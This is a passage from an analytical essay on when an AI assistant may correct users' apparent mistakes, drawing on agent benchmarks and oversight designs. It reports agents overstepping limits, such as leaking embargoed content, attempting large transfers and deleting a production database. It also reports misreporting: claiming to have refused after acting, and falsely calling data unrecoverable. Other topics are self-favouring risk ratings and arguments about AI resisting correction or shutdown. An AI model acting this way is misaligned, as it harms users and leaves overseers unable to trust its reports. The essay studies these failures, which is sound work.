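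Another approach is to compare a task with records of earlier ones instead of asking the model for its confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests this on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email and payments, where a failed run often looks fine. Averaged over four models, stated confidence scored 0.72 at predicting success, while the method using past records scored 0.86. A wrong correction would usually look fine too, since a calendar accepts either the user's date or the AI's. But the method needs records that show which earlier runs failed, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that these take a lot of work to collect because somebody has to run each task and check the result. A personal assistant would probably have even fewer of these records.

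All of these estimates concern whether an agent will complete a task, and a model might be better or worse at judging whether a user has made a mistake. The results still suggest how much an overconfident assistant could get wrong. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro gave itself a 99% chance of success on average, but it solved 22% of the tasks. Under the limit calculated earlier, an assistant that is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence may correct the user if a wrong correction is up to 100 times as bad as a question. If it is right only 22% of the time, the limit falls to about 1.3 times.

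### Stakes

One category in Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests whether an agent stops when the stakes are high. In its requests, such as posting the user's salary details to a company chat channel, there is no sign that the user has thought about the consequences. The agent should point out the risk and ask for confirmation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, 53.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the lowest, 6.7%.

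These requests may not contain a mistake, since a user may want her colleagues to know her salary. The restriction still depends on the same ability to stop when the stakes are high, because an assistant that does not stop at a clear request is unlikely to stop while correcting what it takes for a typing error.

About half the benchmark's tasks ask the agent to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file. The others only ask for a report or an analysis. If models considered the consequences of their actions, they should hold back more reliably when a task would change something. They held back in 58.5% of such cases, compared with 61.8% for reports. The scoring is slightly stricter for tasks that change something, since the agent must refuse and also must not have acted. But the share of answers worded as refusals was also nearly the same, at 63% and 62%. This is only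 a rough test of how models respond to stakes, because some reports can do great harm (a published list of employees' medical leave, for instance) and many changes are trivial.

Individual runs show more clearly that models can have the relevant information and ignore it. GPT-5.4 mentioned that a document was labeled confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. Three other models tried to transfer $5 million, and the payments failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

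In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have refused, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention. In one task, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that her instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had especially high rates of post-hoc abstention, at 10.1% and 8.6% on tasks that change something. This behavior is particularly harmful under the restriction, which relies on users to notice and undo wrong corrections, because a user who has been told that nothing happened has no reason to check.

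In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) blame agents' readiness to go ahead without checking on the way developers evaluate them. In one widely used database test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked. Some graders give zero points both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. Under such scoring, guessing is usually the better strategy. Training may add to the problem, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident ones that complete the task. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on how the tests and training work rather than on an experiment in which changing the scoring changed the behaviour.

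The newest models that Liu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have come out since, but their greater capability may not make them hold back more reliably. Later Claude and Gemini models held back better than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively, but later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back.

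### Reversibility

Tests of how well models predict an action's consequences often combine reversibility with harm. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites, which trained annotators sorted into three levels of risk. Safe actions have trivial effects that the user can undo immediately, such as typing a review without submitting it. Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. High-risk actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may affect other people, such as deleting an account or sending an email.

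The boundary between low and high risk is close to the one between allowed and forbidden corrections, so these labels test fairly directly whether a model could apply the restriction. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3. They chose the right risk level less than 60% of the time and recognized fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. If corrections resembled these actions, an assistant relying on such a model would treat more than 40% of forbidden corrections as allowed.

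After Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model on part of the data, its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognized rose from 20% to 76%. That is still far from sufficient. Zheng and colleagues argue that even recognizing 95% would be unacceptable for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would get through.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because annotators who were unsure about an action could carry it out to see what it did, while the models had to predict the result. But the test was also easier than real use, because the right label did not depend on who the user was. The models rated each action from the web page and a description of the risk levels. In real use, the stakes can depend on facts the page doesn't show, such as whether a visiting relative is allergic to the cow's milk being ordered.

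An earlier study, *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), found that language models made the opposite error, overestimating the impact of actions in phone apps. An assistant with this tendency would ask too many questions but make few dangerous corrections. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies used different models and standards. Zheng and colleagues' annotators judged the consequences of an action, while Zhang and colleagues compared the models' ratings with how much control people wanted over the action. Someone may want to approve a message personally even if sending it would do little harm.

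Zhang and colleagues also found that reversibility was hard to define, let alone predict. They began with three levels: actions that users can reverse instantly, in several steps, or only with outside help. The 12 experts they consulted thought this was too simple. Some apps let users retract a message for only two minutes, and cancelling an order is easy before it ships but difficult afterwards. Reversing an action can also leave traces, such as a confirmation email. Giving the models the resulting list of categories improved their judgement of overall impact, but they still could not reliably classify the subtler effects.

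The AI system that proposed reversibility ratings for Waghmare and Sufi made at least one clear error. It rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it overlooked an option to save the output to a file. An assistant could easily make the same error, since the tool's name suggests that it only reads.

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible relied on Claude's ratings. When irreversible actions are this rare, even a low error rate can distort the figure badly. If Claude wrongly rated one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. If it missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other errors, the true share would be 1.6%. The estimate therefore gives a rough idea of how agents behave, but it is weak evidence of how well Claude can recognize an irreversible action before taking it.

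An agent can also be wrong about reversibility after it has acted. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted his production database even though he had told it to make no changes, then said that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said that the company had backups.

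Before an assistant acts, wrongly believing that the action is irreversible is the safer error under the restriction, because at worst it leads to an unnecessary question. After the assistant acts, the same error can make a recoverable loss permanent, because the user may believe the assistant and not try to restore anything before the backup expires. One incident can't show how common such errors are, but it does suggest that software should show users what they can restore, so that they don't have to rely on what the assistant tells them.

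### The three judgments together

None of these studies measures all three judgments together on requests that contain a user's mistake. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they never give agents credit for correcting a mistake. They record whether an agent holds back without asking how confident it is or whether it thinks the action can be undone. Kaddour and colleagues measure confidence on tasks that don't involve a user's mistake. Zheng and colleagues have models rate actions that no user has requested. Benchmarks for clarifying questions mostly use requests that lack details rather than requests that contain mistakes.

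Researchers cannot work out how often an assistant makes these errors together from the separate error rates alone. Suppose an assistant is badly overconfident in 10% of cases and underestimates the stakes in 10%. If the errors were independent, both would occur in 1% of cases, but if the same misunderstanding caused both, they could occur together in as many as 10%. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to collect the assistant's judgments of confidence, stakes and reversibility on the same request.

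They would also need to know what the user meant, which requires a different kind of pair from those in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Both versions would contain the same request, but in one the user has made a mistake and in the other she means what she typed. In the lunch example, the friend's email might suggest Thursday in both versions, but in one the friend has since moved the lunch to Friday by phone. An assistant that has no record of the call will get one version wrong whether it corrects the request or follows it. The test would therefore have to measure how much harm each error does and whether the user could still undo it, as well as how often the assistant guesses right. In the rent example, where the same two digits are swapped in both versions, the assistant should ask each time, and a test that rewarded only correct guesses would discourage asking.

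## Is it circular to let the assistant decide when it may correct?

People who call it circular to let the assistant apply the restriction to itself may have any of three objections in mind:

- Regress: the assistant's judgment of the stakes needs checking as much as its judgment of the user does. If the assistant does the checking too, that check also needs a check.
- Shared error: one misreading of the situation can make the assistant suspect a mistake that isn't there and also make the correction look harmless.
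- Bias: an assistant trained to finish tasks may lean towards whatever reading lets it go ahead.

The regress would remain even if the assistant were nearly always right, because it concerns what justifies relying on the assistant's judgment. Shared error and bias are claims about how assistants go wrong, so experiments can test them.

### Checking the check

Suppose an assistant thinks a user has misspelled a client's name in a contract, and considers the correction trivial. Its developer has told it to double-check, so it reviews its reasoning twice and finds it sound both times. If the assistant has the wrong client in mind, it will probably repeat that mistake in both reviews.

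Such checks can still be useful because a second look catches some errors. The number caught depends on whether errors that survive one check also tend to survive the next. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a system that releases an answer only if it passes several checks in a row. Each wrong answer has its own probability of passing a check, which stays the same for every check. The model covers both repeated runs of one AI system and several systems with the same blind spots.

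If a single check lets through 20% of the assistant's wrong judgments, three independent checks would let through only 0.8%. But suppose 10% of the wrong judgments lie in a blind spot and always pass, while each check independently lets through one in nine of the rest. A single check still lets through 20%, but three let through 10.1%, and more checks cannot bring this below 10%.

The paper also points out that a system can be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching the ones it tends to make. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant can judge the stakes should therefore test it on cases where it wrongly suspected a mistake, because ready-made examples could make it look better than it is.

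### Doubt as a way out

The assistant might escape the regress by doubting itself enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that ordinary uncertainty is not enough, though he had in mind AI far more capable than a calendar assistant. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote much of the AI material, describes the agent he would want. That agent would treat its own design as possibly faulty, let outsiders review its calculations before it took any drastic step, and distrust even its own prediction of what they would say. An agent that is merely uncertain about its goals instead averages over the possibilities and "plunges straight ahead on the maximizing action".

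This applies to everyday requests because an assistant that minimizes expected loss averages in the same way. Suppose it is about to delete a project folder and wants to make a fresh backup first. It estimates a 99% chance that an unwanted copy would cause a loss of 1 and a 1% chance that the loss would be 20. The average is 1.19, so it makes the copy. If it never considered that the files might be confidential, the average leaves out the loss of 500 that copying them would then cause. If the assistant doubted the 1%, it would only be adding another estimate of its own.

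Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference is that an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they value can lose that reason as it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, whose members devised the off-switch game. While the AI is unsure, it has a reason to let people stop it, because their decision is evidence about their values. But it can also get such evidence by watching them. Once it has learned all that its starting assumptions allow, it learns nothing new from their objections and has no further reason to defer. An AI that foresees this may already have a reason to avoid being stopped.

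Letting the AI decide when to correct users does no harm if its starting assumptions lead it to the right values. If they don't, the AI will be confidently wrong and have a reason to resist anyone who tries to fix those assumptions. Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people's behaviour doesn't help either, because it would then have no reason to defer to them.

The longer an assistant watches a user pay rent to the same account, the less it expects to learn by asking about an unfamiliar account number, even if it has never considered that landlords change banks. The restriction still bars it from correcting the number without asking.

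The part about resisting shutdown matters much less, since an assistant can enter a lunch on the wrong day without wanting to stay switched on. Some people also doubt that current systems behave as Yudkowsky expected. An objection posted with *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that seems to understand that it is an AI running on a computer. That understanding was supposed to be enough for an AI to start reasoning about how to avoid shutdown, yet the critic doubts that anyone expects this model to hack into Anthropic to prevent its retirement. Even if the critic is right, an assistant can still become too sure of a user's habits.

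Arbital also advises against relying only on an agent's humility, because it is hard to test whether that humility would last as the agent became more capable. It recommends adding separate safeguards, such as a suspend button and conservative planning. The restriction could be such a safeguard, but in its simplest form it still relies on the assistant to recognize when it applies.

### One misreading, two errors

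A user whose doctor has just prescribed a sleeping tablet asks her assistant to set a daily 8 pm reminder to take her tablet. The assistant doesn't know about the prescription. She has taken a vitamin tablet at 8 am for years, so it assumes that "pm" is a slip and sets the reminder for the morning, shortly before she drives to work. It also assumes that a wrong guess would hardly matter, since a badly timed vitamin does no harm. Because it doesn't know about the sleeping tablet, the assistant misjudges both what she meant and how much harm a mistake could do.

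How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. Take 500 requests in which the user means what she typed and a wrong correction would be costly. Suppose the assistant falsely suspects a mistake in 10% of them and misreads the stakes as low in 10%. Without the restriction, it would act on all 50 false suspicions. With it, the assistant makes a costly wrong correction only if it also misreads the stakes. If the errors are independent, this happens in

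500 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 cases

If they always coincide, it happens in 50, and the restriction prevents nothing.

| Share of the 50 false suspicions with misread stakes | Costly wrong corrections | Number the restriction prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 5 | 45 |
| 30% | 15 | 35 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 100% (errors always coincide) | 50 | 0 |

In general, if r is the correlation between the two errors, the expected number of costly wrong corrections is 5 + 45r. Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number, from 5 to 14. In every row of the table, the assistant judges the stakes correctly in 90% of the 500 cases, so a developer who tested only that ability could not tell from the result whether the restriction would prevent 45 costly corrections or none. The assumed rates are also optimistic, since the web-browsing models that Zheng and colleagues tested missed more than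 40% of high-risk actions.

The same problem arises in software engineering when an AI agent tests a program it wrote. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that misunderstands what a program should do and builds the misunderstanding into both the program and the tests, so the program passes. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same misunderstanding, which it could do by reading the first agent's explanation. If both agents run on the same model, they may make some of the same errors even without contact. The paper leaves open whether separating them is enough.

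*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models judged wrong answers that they and the other models had given to questions about medical images. Each judged in a fresh conversation, without knowing which model had produced an answer. Even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each wrong answer was, the models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. This is evidence that an AI system's judgments share errors. But the models were checking the same answers they had given, whereas an assistant under the restriction judges two different things, what the user meant and what harm a wrong guess would do. Errors in those two judgments might overlap less.

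### Why underestimates get through

The assistant would treat some high-stakes cases as low-stakes even if its errors were independent and its estimates were right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. An option can have the best estimate because it is good or because it is overrated, so overrated options are chosen disproportionately often. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses this to explain why the checkout lane you pick tends to be slower than you expected.

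EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler's original paper. Someone estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The effect is weaker when the true values differ, but it fades slowly. When they are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced the 0.22 they first printed.

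The restriction selects for low estimates of loss. For example, an assistant might face 1,000 cases, in 500 of which a wrong correction causes a loss of 50 and in the other 500 a loss of 5. It corrects only if it estimates the loss at less than 10. Its estimate is right 80% of the time, too low 10% and too high 10%.

| True loss | Correct estimates | Underestimates | Overestimates | Cases under the limit |
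|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 at 5 | 50 at 1 | 50 at 9 | 500 |
| 50 | 400 at 50 | 50 at 5 | 50 at 95 | 50 |

Across all 1,000 cases, the average estimate equals the average true loss, 27.5. But the 550 cases under the limit have an average estimate of 5 and an average true loss of about 9. Underestimates make up 10% of all cases but 18% of those under the limit, and that 18% would rise if high-loss cases were more common. If 900 of the 1,000 cases were high-loss, nearly half of those under the limit would be high-loss too.

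Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate using what is known about such cases in general, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the example, 450 cases have an estimate of 5, but 50 of them actually involve large losses, so an estimate of 5 should count as a loss of 10. This works only if someone knows how common large losses are and how often the assistant misses them, and the regress returns if the assistant supplies those figures.

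### Leaning towards going ahead

If training rewards an assistant for finishing tasks, it may learn to judge stakes as low too often, because that judgment lets it correct the request and carry on. The restriction doesn't always create this pressure, since it also lets the assistant comply with the request as written. The pressure should be strongest when complying would obviously fail, such as when the user has typed an address that doesn't exist, because the assistant must then either correct the address or stop.

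There is good evidence that agents tend to act rather than stop. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that they should have questioned or refused. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names, ran one without reading it and deleted all the files. On the 30 tasks with ambiguous or missing details, the models showed an intention to go ahead 74.0% of the time on average and carried it out 42.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4 showed this intention least often (56.7%) and DeepSeek-R1 most often (90.0%). Prompts that told the agents to reflect first reduced the problem but did not remove it.

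The 74.0% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. They also found that some agents justified a harmful action simply by saying that the user had requested it. Treating a request as a reason to comply would also make an assistant less likely to correct anything.

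Whether an assistant stays within its limits also depends on its software and its prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents do things the user never approved during harmless programming tasks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarizes about 7,500 runs, agents did so much less often in software that asks before continuing. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did in 17.1% of runs without that statement. An assistant may therefore follow the restriction less in everyday use than in tests where the prompt states the limits.

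None of this shows that agents underestimate the stakes, since they might see the risk and go ahead anyway. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the assistant's judgment. They had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as changes to a program or emails that leaked documents. The action appeared either in a new conversation or as something the model had just done. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a program change that followed malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

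Longer reasoning did not reliably help, but moving the action to a new conversation largely avoided the bias. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. These results are another reason for an assistant to make its judgments before it drafts a corrected request. But Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and don't know how strong the bias is in long, realistic ones.

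*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that a small language model trained towards a certain behaviour increasingly reinterpreted rules against that behaviour and played down its harm.

The evidence for a bias specific to correction is still weak. None of these experiments had an assistant suspect a user's mistake and then estimate how much harm a wrong correction would do. Zhang and colleagues found that models overestimated the impact of actions in phone apps, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. But the bias wouldn't have to be large to matter. If it raised the share of high-stakes cases that the assistant misjudges from 10% to 30%, the assistant would make 15 high-stakes wrong corrections under the restriction instead of 5 in the example of 500 requests, even with independent errors.

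### People also judge the limits of their discretion

An employer may let a clerk correct typing errors in letters but tell him to ask before changing the terms of a contract. The clerk has to decide whether adding a missing "not" would fix a typing error or change the terms. Every job with any discretion involves judgments like this, and few people would call the arrangement circular.

This is a good answer to the regress objection. If one unchecked judgment were enough to rule out a delegation, nobody could delegate anything. Employers rely on clerks because they have seen the clerks' work, can ask them for reasons, and will hear from customers if something goes wrong.

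The comparison with a clerk is less reassuring about shared errors. A clerk who misunderstands a letter may also misjudge how much a change to it matters, but different clerks tend to misunderstand different letters, whereas copies of one AI model are likely to misunderstand the same ones. Even different models often make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong.

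More recent models may share fewer errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of other agents' work. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. Checking work is different from forecasting, so the results may not conflict. But even if different models make different mistakes, a million users of the same assistant are exposed to the same model's blind spots, whereas a large firm's customers deal with many different clerks.

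The comparison doesn't answer the bias objection, since people have similar biases. Khullar and colleagues cite research showing that people put more into a failing plan because they started it, and remember their own choices as better than they were. Employers also rarely leave the limits entirely to the clerk. They may let him refund up to $50 without asking, but he can't decide for himself that an $80 refund is within the limit. The restriction in its simplest form gives the assistant more discretion than the clerk has.

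### Fewer errors inside the circle

A rule can be useful even if the system it restricts also applies it. In the example of 500 requests, the assistant judges its own cases in every row of the table, but the restriction prevents 45 harmful corrections if the errors are independent and 35 if the overlap is 30%. This is enough to answer the regress objection. It is fair to ask why anyone should trust the assistant's last judgment, but we can show that the restriction helps by counting the assistant's errors, without settling that question.

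This reply to the problem of shared error gets weaker as the overlap grows. It also assumes that users behave the same way with and without the restriction. Suppose users of an unrestricted assistant check its work and catch half of its 50 harmful corrections in time, which leaves 25. If they hear that the assistant now corrects only trivial matters, they may stop checking. The restriction then makes things worse if the overlap is above 50%, because more than 25 harmful corrections get through uncaught.

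How well the rule guards against bias depends largely on its wording. A biased assistant can classify almost anything as "low-stakes", but it has less room to misjudge whether an email has been sent. A reversibility test is therefore less vulnerable to bias than a stakes test, as long as the assistant applies it to facts of this kind rather than to a guess about whether the user could probably sort things out later.

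### Is harm easier to judge than intention?

The assistant would need to know about the landlord's bank to tell whether a user meant the new account number, but it only has to recognize that the transfer is a month's rent to know that a mistake would be costly. If the stakes are usually this easy to judge, the assistant can be good at recognizing when it must not guess what a user wants, even if its guesses are often wrong.

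Judging the stakes by the type of action is the most promising reply to the shared-error objection, because the assistant then doesn't rely on its beliefs about the user. Its false belief about the landlord can't make the transfer look low-stakes. The reply also leaves less room for bias, since recognizing a payment takes little interpretation. The assistant still has to classify the action, so the regress doesn't end, but other people can easily check the classification.

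The reply fails when the harm depends on something private. Correcting a request about a reminder, a carton of milk or a backup copy looks harmless as a type of action. It becomes harmful because of a new prescription, a visiting nephew's allergy or a confidential file. The same facts explain why the user made an unusual request, so an assistant that doesn't know them is likely to misjudge both the request and the stakes.

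Suppose that in 40 of the 50 false suspicions, the type of action shows that a wrong correction would be costly, and that the assistant overlooks this 5% of the time. In the other 10, the harm depends on the same fact that the assistant missed when it suspected a mistake, so it misreads the stakes every time. The number of costly wrong corrections is then

40 × 0.05 + 10 = 12

The restriction prevents 38 of the 50 cases, but 10 of the remaining 12 come from facts the assistant didn't know. If the assistant got better at recognizing high-stakes types of action, that could prevent at most the other two.

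## Can someone or something else make the judgment?

A developer could prevent those two without improving the assistant, by listing types of action and their stakes in advance and having the software check each correction against that list before it goes ahead. The assistant would still decide whether the user had made a mistake, but it would no longer decide whether a payment is high-stakes.

### Lists written in advance

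Waghmare and Sufi's classifier compares each tool call with a set of written records, without using a language model, and treats any call it doesn't recognize as irreversible. Every tool starts in the class of its broadest effect. A rule can move a particular call to a lower class, but should do so only if the call fits a narrow description of something harmless, not just because it lacks an alarming word. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also trigger a function that changes something.

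The details of a call matter in an ordinary calendar too. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts calls into four tiers. It puts adding a private event in the second tier, rescheduling a meeting and notifying the attendees in the third, and deleting a recurring event in the fourth and highest. Under such a list, the assistant could move a lunch that only the user can see, but not one where the change would send her friend a message.

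Lists can disagree about what makes an action safe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence, with a hold on an account, for example, graded as partially reversible. It then gives each agent a permitted set and a prohibited set. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, also grades actions by how far they can reach. It puts uploading code in the same tier as editing a file because the software only allows uploads to servers named beforehand, even though an upload can't be undone. The restriction would not allow an irreversible correction just because its reach was limited.

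A list is most useful against bias, since the assistant can't relabel a payment as trivial halfway through a task. It also eases the regress, because other people can inspect one list at leisure instead of checking a new judgment with each request. But somebody has to write the list, and when Sufi reassessed Waghmare and Sufi's 148 ratings, only 75 matched. Their software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the result shows that the software follows the list without showing that the list is right.

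Shared error shrinks only where the type of action reveals the harm, because no list of actions contains the nephew's allergy.

### A rule that works in one direction

Sometimes the assistant does know the private fact. Suppose a list classifies changes to reminders as low-stakes, and the assistant has read the doctor's email about the sleeping tablet. It should be free to ask before it moves the 8 pm reminder to the morning. The opposite freedom is dangerous, because an assistant that can lower the listed stakes can talk itself past the list. A one-way rule allows it only to raise them:

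stakes that count = max(listed stakes, assistant's estimate)

The assistant can then turn a permitted correction into a question, but it can never turn a required question into a correction.

Waghmare and Sufi come close to this. When a call has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo sets its class. Whoever deploys the agent may raise a class but may lower it only with a documented reason. Nobody may lower the class of an action while it still discloses information to outsiders.

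Under a one-way rule, an assistant that leans towards going ahead with corrections can't make any that the list rules out. It can still fail to treat a matter as higher-stakes when it should, and it has no reason to do so if it never saw the doctor's email.

The rule also produces unnecessary questions. Suppose the assistant suspects 1,000 slips like the lunch date and rates the stakes too high in 200 of them. Correcting has an expected loss of 0.1 each time and asking has a loss of 1, so the extra questions add 200 × 0.9 = 180 units of loss. That is worth accepting if the assistant's other warnings prevent a single loss of 500, such as copying the confidential folder, but not if they prevent nothing. The calculation assumes the assistant asks whenever it raises the stakes. If it followed the instruction as written instead, it could decide that backing up a folder was too risky and then delete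 the only copy.

### Saving the earlier state first

An assistant may wrongly predict that an action can be undone, but a program can check whether a saved copy exists. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only once a copy is confirmed. They also require whoever deploys the agent to declare what the software will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. Restoring a copy of a private file undoes only the changes to that file. It doesn't undo a payment, a change in access rights or an automatic process that the edit sets off.

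This makes reversibility independent of the assistant's opinion, which weakens both the regress and the bias objection. But few actions may qualify. Waghmare and Sufi applied the idea to their recorded agent runs, and only 15 of the 12,076 calls met the conditions. In the harmless runs, saving first removed one of 1,904 approval requests. Those runs came from tests with simulated banks, shops and offices, so an assistant that mostly edits a user's own documents would gain more.

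Somebody still has to decide what to save. In one database test, an agent created a table and the undo command deleted it, but a new, empty internal table remained in the database. This leftover was harmless, but a plan that saved only the user's tables would have missed it. *L3M* avoids part of this decision by saving the agent's work on every turn, whether or not anyone expects to need it. It also separates effects that the software can fully reverse from those where it can restore the agent's own state but the result may already have reached the outside world.

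Saving a copy first is less helpful against shared error. If the user wants confidential files deleted, keeping a copy is itself harmful. And a saved version of the tablet reminder doesn't help a woman who takes her sleeping tablet before driving to work.

### A score for recovery

*POLAR* replaces the assistant's opinion with a calculation. A person first labels each tool's effect as one that can be undone exactly, under a stated condition, or with some loss. Two other labels mark effects that are permanent because the action uses something up or sends something outside.

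Before the agent acts, the program goes through the proposed actions from last to first and looks for a way to undo each one, checking any conditions against the current database. The undo steps form a recovery sequence, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

The program blocks the actions if it can't complete a sequence or the score is below 0.80. In an invented example, an agent wants to book a hotel, add a suitcase and change a flight, and the undo steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.765. The average is about 0.92, but the program blocks the plan because the flight change alone is too hard to undo.

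No language model takes part in the decision, so a model's bias toward finishing the task can't affect the score. It still takes judgment to choose the threshold and the weights, which a person assigns. In one diagnostic run on airline tasks, every decision included an option that passed at a threshold of 0.50, but only 36.6% did at 0.80 and 17.6% at 0.85.

*POLAR* reports mixed results from testing six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four smaller models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. But the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in the shop, where the program mostly blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted.

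It is also unclear whether the recovery sequences helped. In a separate airline test, the full version gained 0.080, while a version that could find almost no way to undo anything, and so blocked nearly every change, gained 0.087. The experiments never carried out a recovery sequence, so nobody knows whether the planned steps would have worked. Task scores also do not measure prevented harm.

### A checkpoint before the action

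Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add a checkpoint that runs three checks after the agent decides to use a tool and before the tool runs. The first looks for missing details, such as which of two employees named Sarah should get a bonus. The second queries the system to confirm its state, for instance that a restarted server is running again. In the third, a separate model, GPT-4o, reads the conversation without the agent's reasoning and judges whether the user explicitly approved the action.

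They argue that company policy, not the model, should define which actions have a high impact, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive. The second model then has a narrower task than an assistant under the restriction, because it only has to check whether the user approved the action and doesn't have to estimate the harm.

Seven models were tested on 144 simulated requests about staff records and computer servers. The agent was supposed to stop in 120 of them. In the other 24, the user had given everything needed, including approval. The table shows how four of the models did with no safety instructions, with cautious instructions in the prompt, and with the checkpoint.

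| Model | Hazardous requests blocked: none / prompt / checkpoint | Safe requests completed: none / prompt / checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |

The checkpoint blocked the most hazardous requests for all seven models. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 13% to agents that stopped on their own before calling a tool, so not all of these were dangerous actions that got through.

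The improvement on safe requests is less certain. There were only 24 of them, and GPT-4o went from completing one to completing 22. The agents with the checkpoint got an extra instruction not to ask again if the user had already approved, which could explain part of the difference. All 144 requests were also variations on 24 originals.

The third check would be strict if applied to corrections. The user approved what she typed, not the corrected request, so a careful judge would find no approval and make the assistant ask. A looser judge might decide that "pay my rent" approves using the usual account, repeating the assistant's error.

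### Do models trained alike err alike?

A second judge weakens the shared-error objection only if it makes different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agree more often on wrong answers. The natural remedy is a judge from another company, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues found support for it in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). When models checked answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, checking helped most if the answer came from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from their own family.

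Among the most capable recent models, this remedy may be failing. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If each is wrong 8% of the time, the probability that a second model is wrong when the first is wrong is

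0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

Independent judges would share only 8% of their errors. Among all the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, those from different companies were about as correlated with one another (0.42) as Google's models were (0.40).

Older panels had the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average error correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

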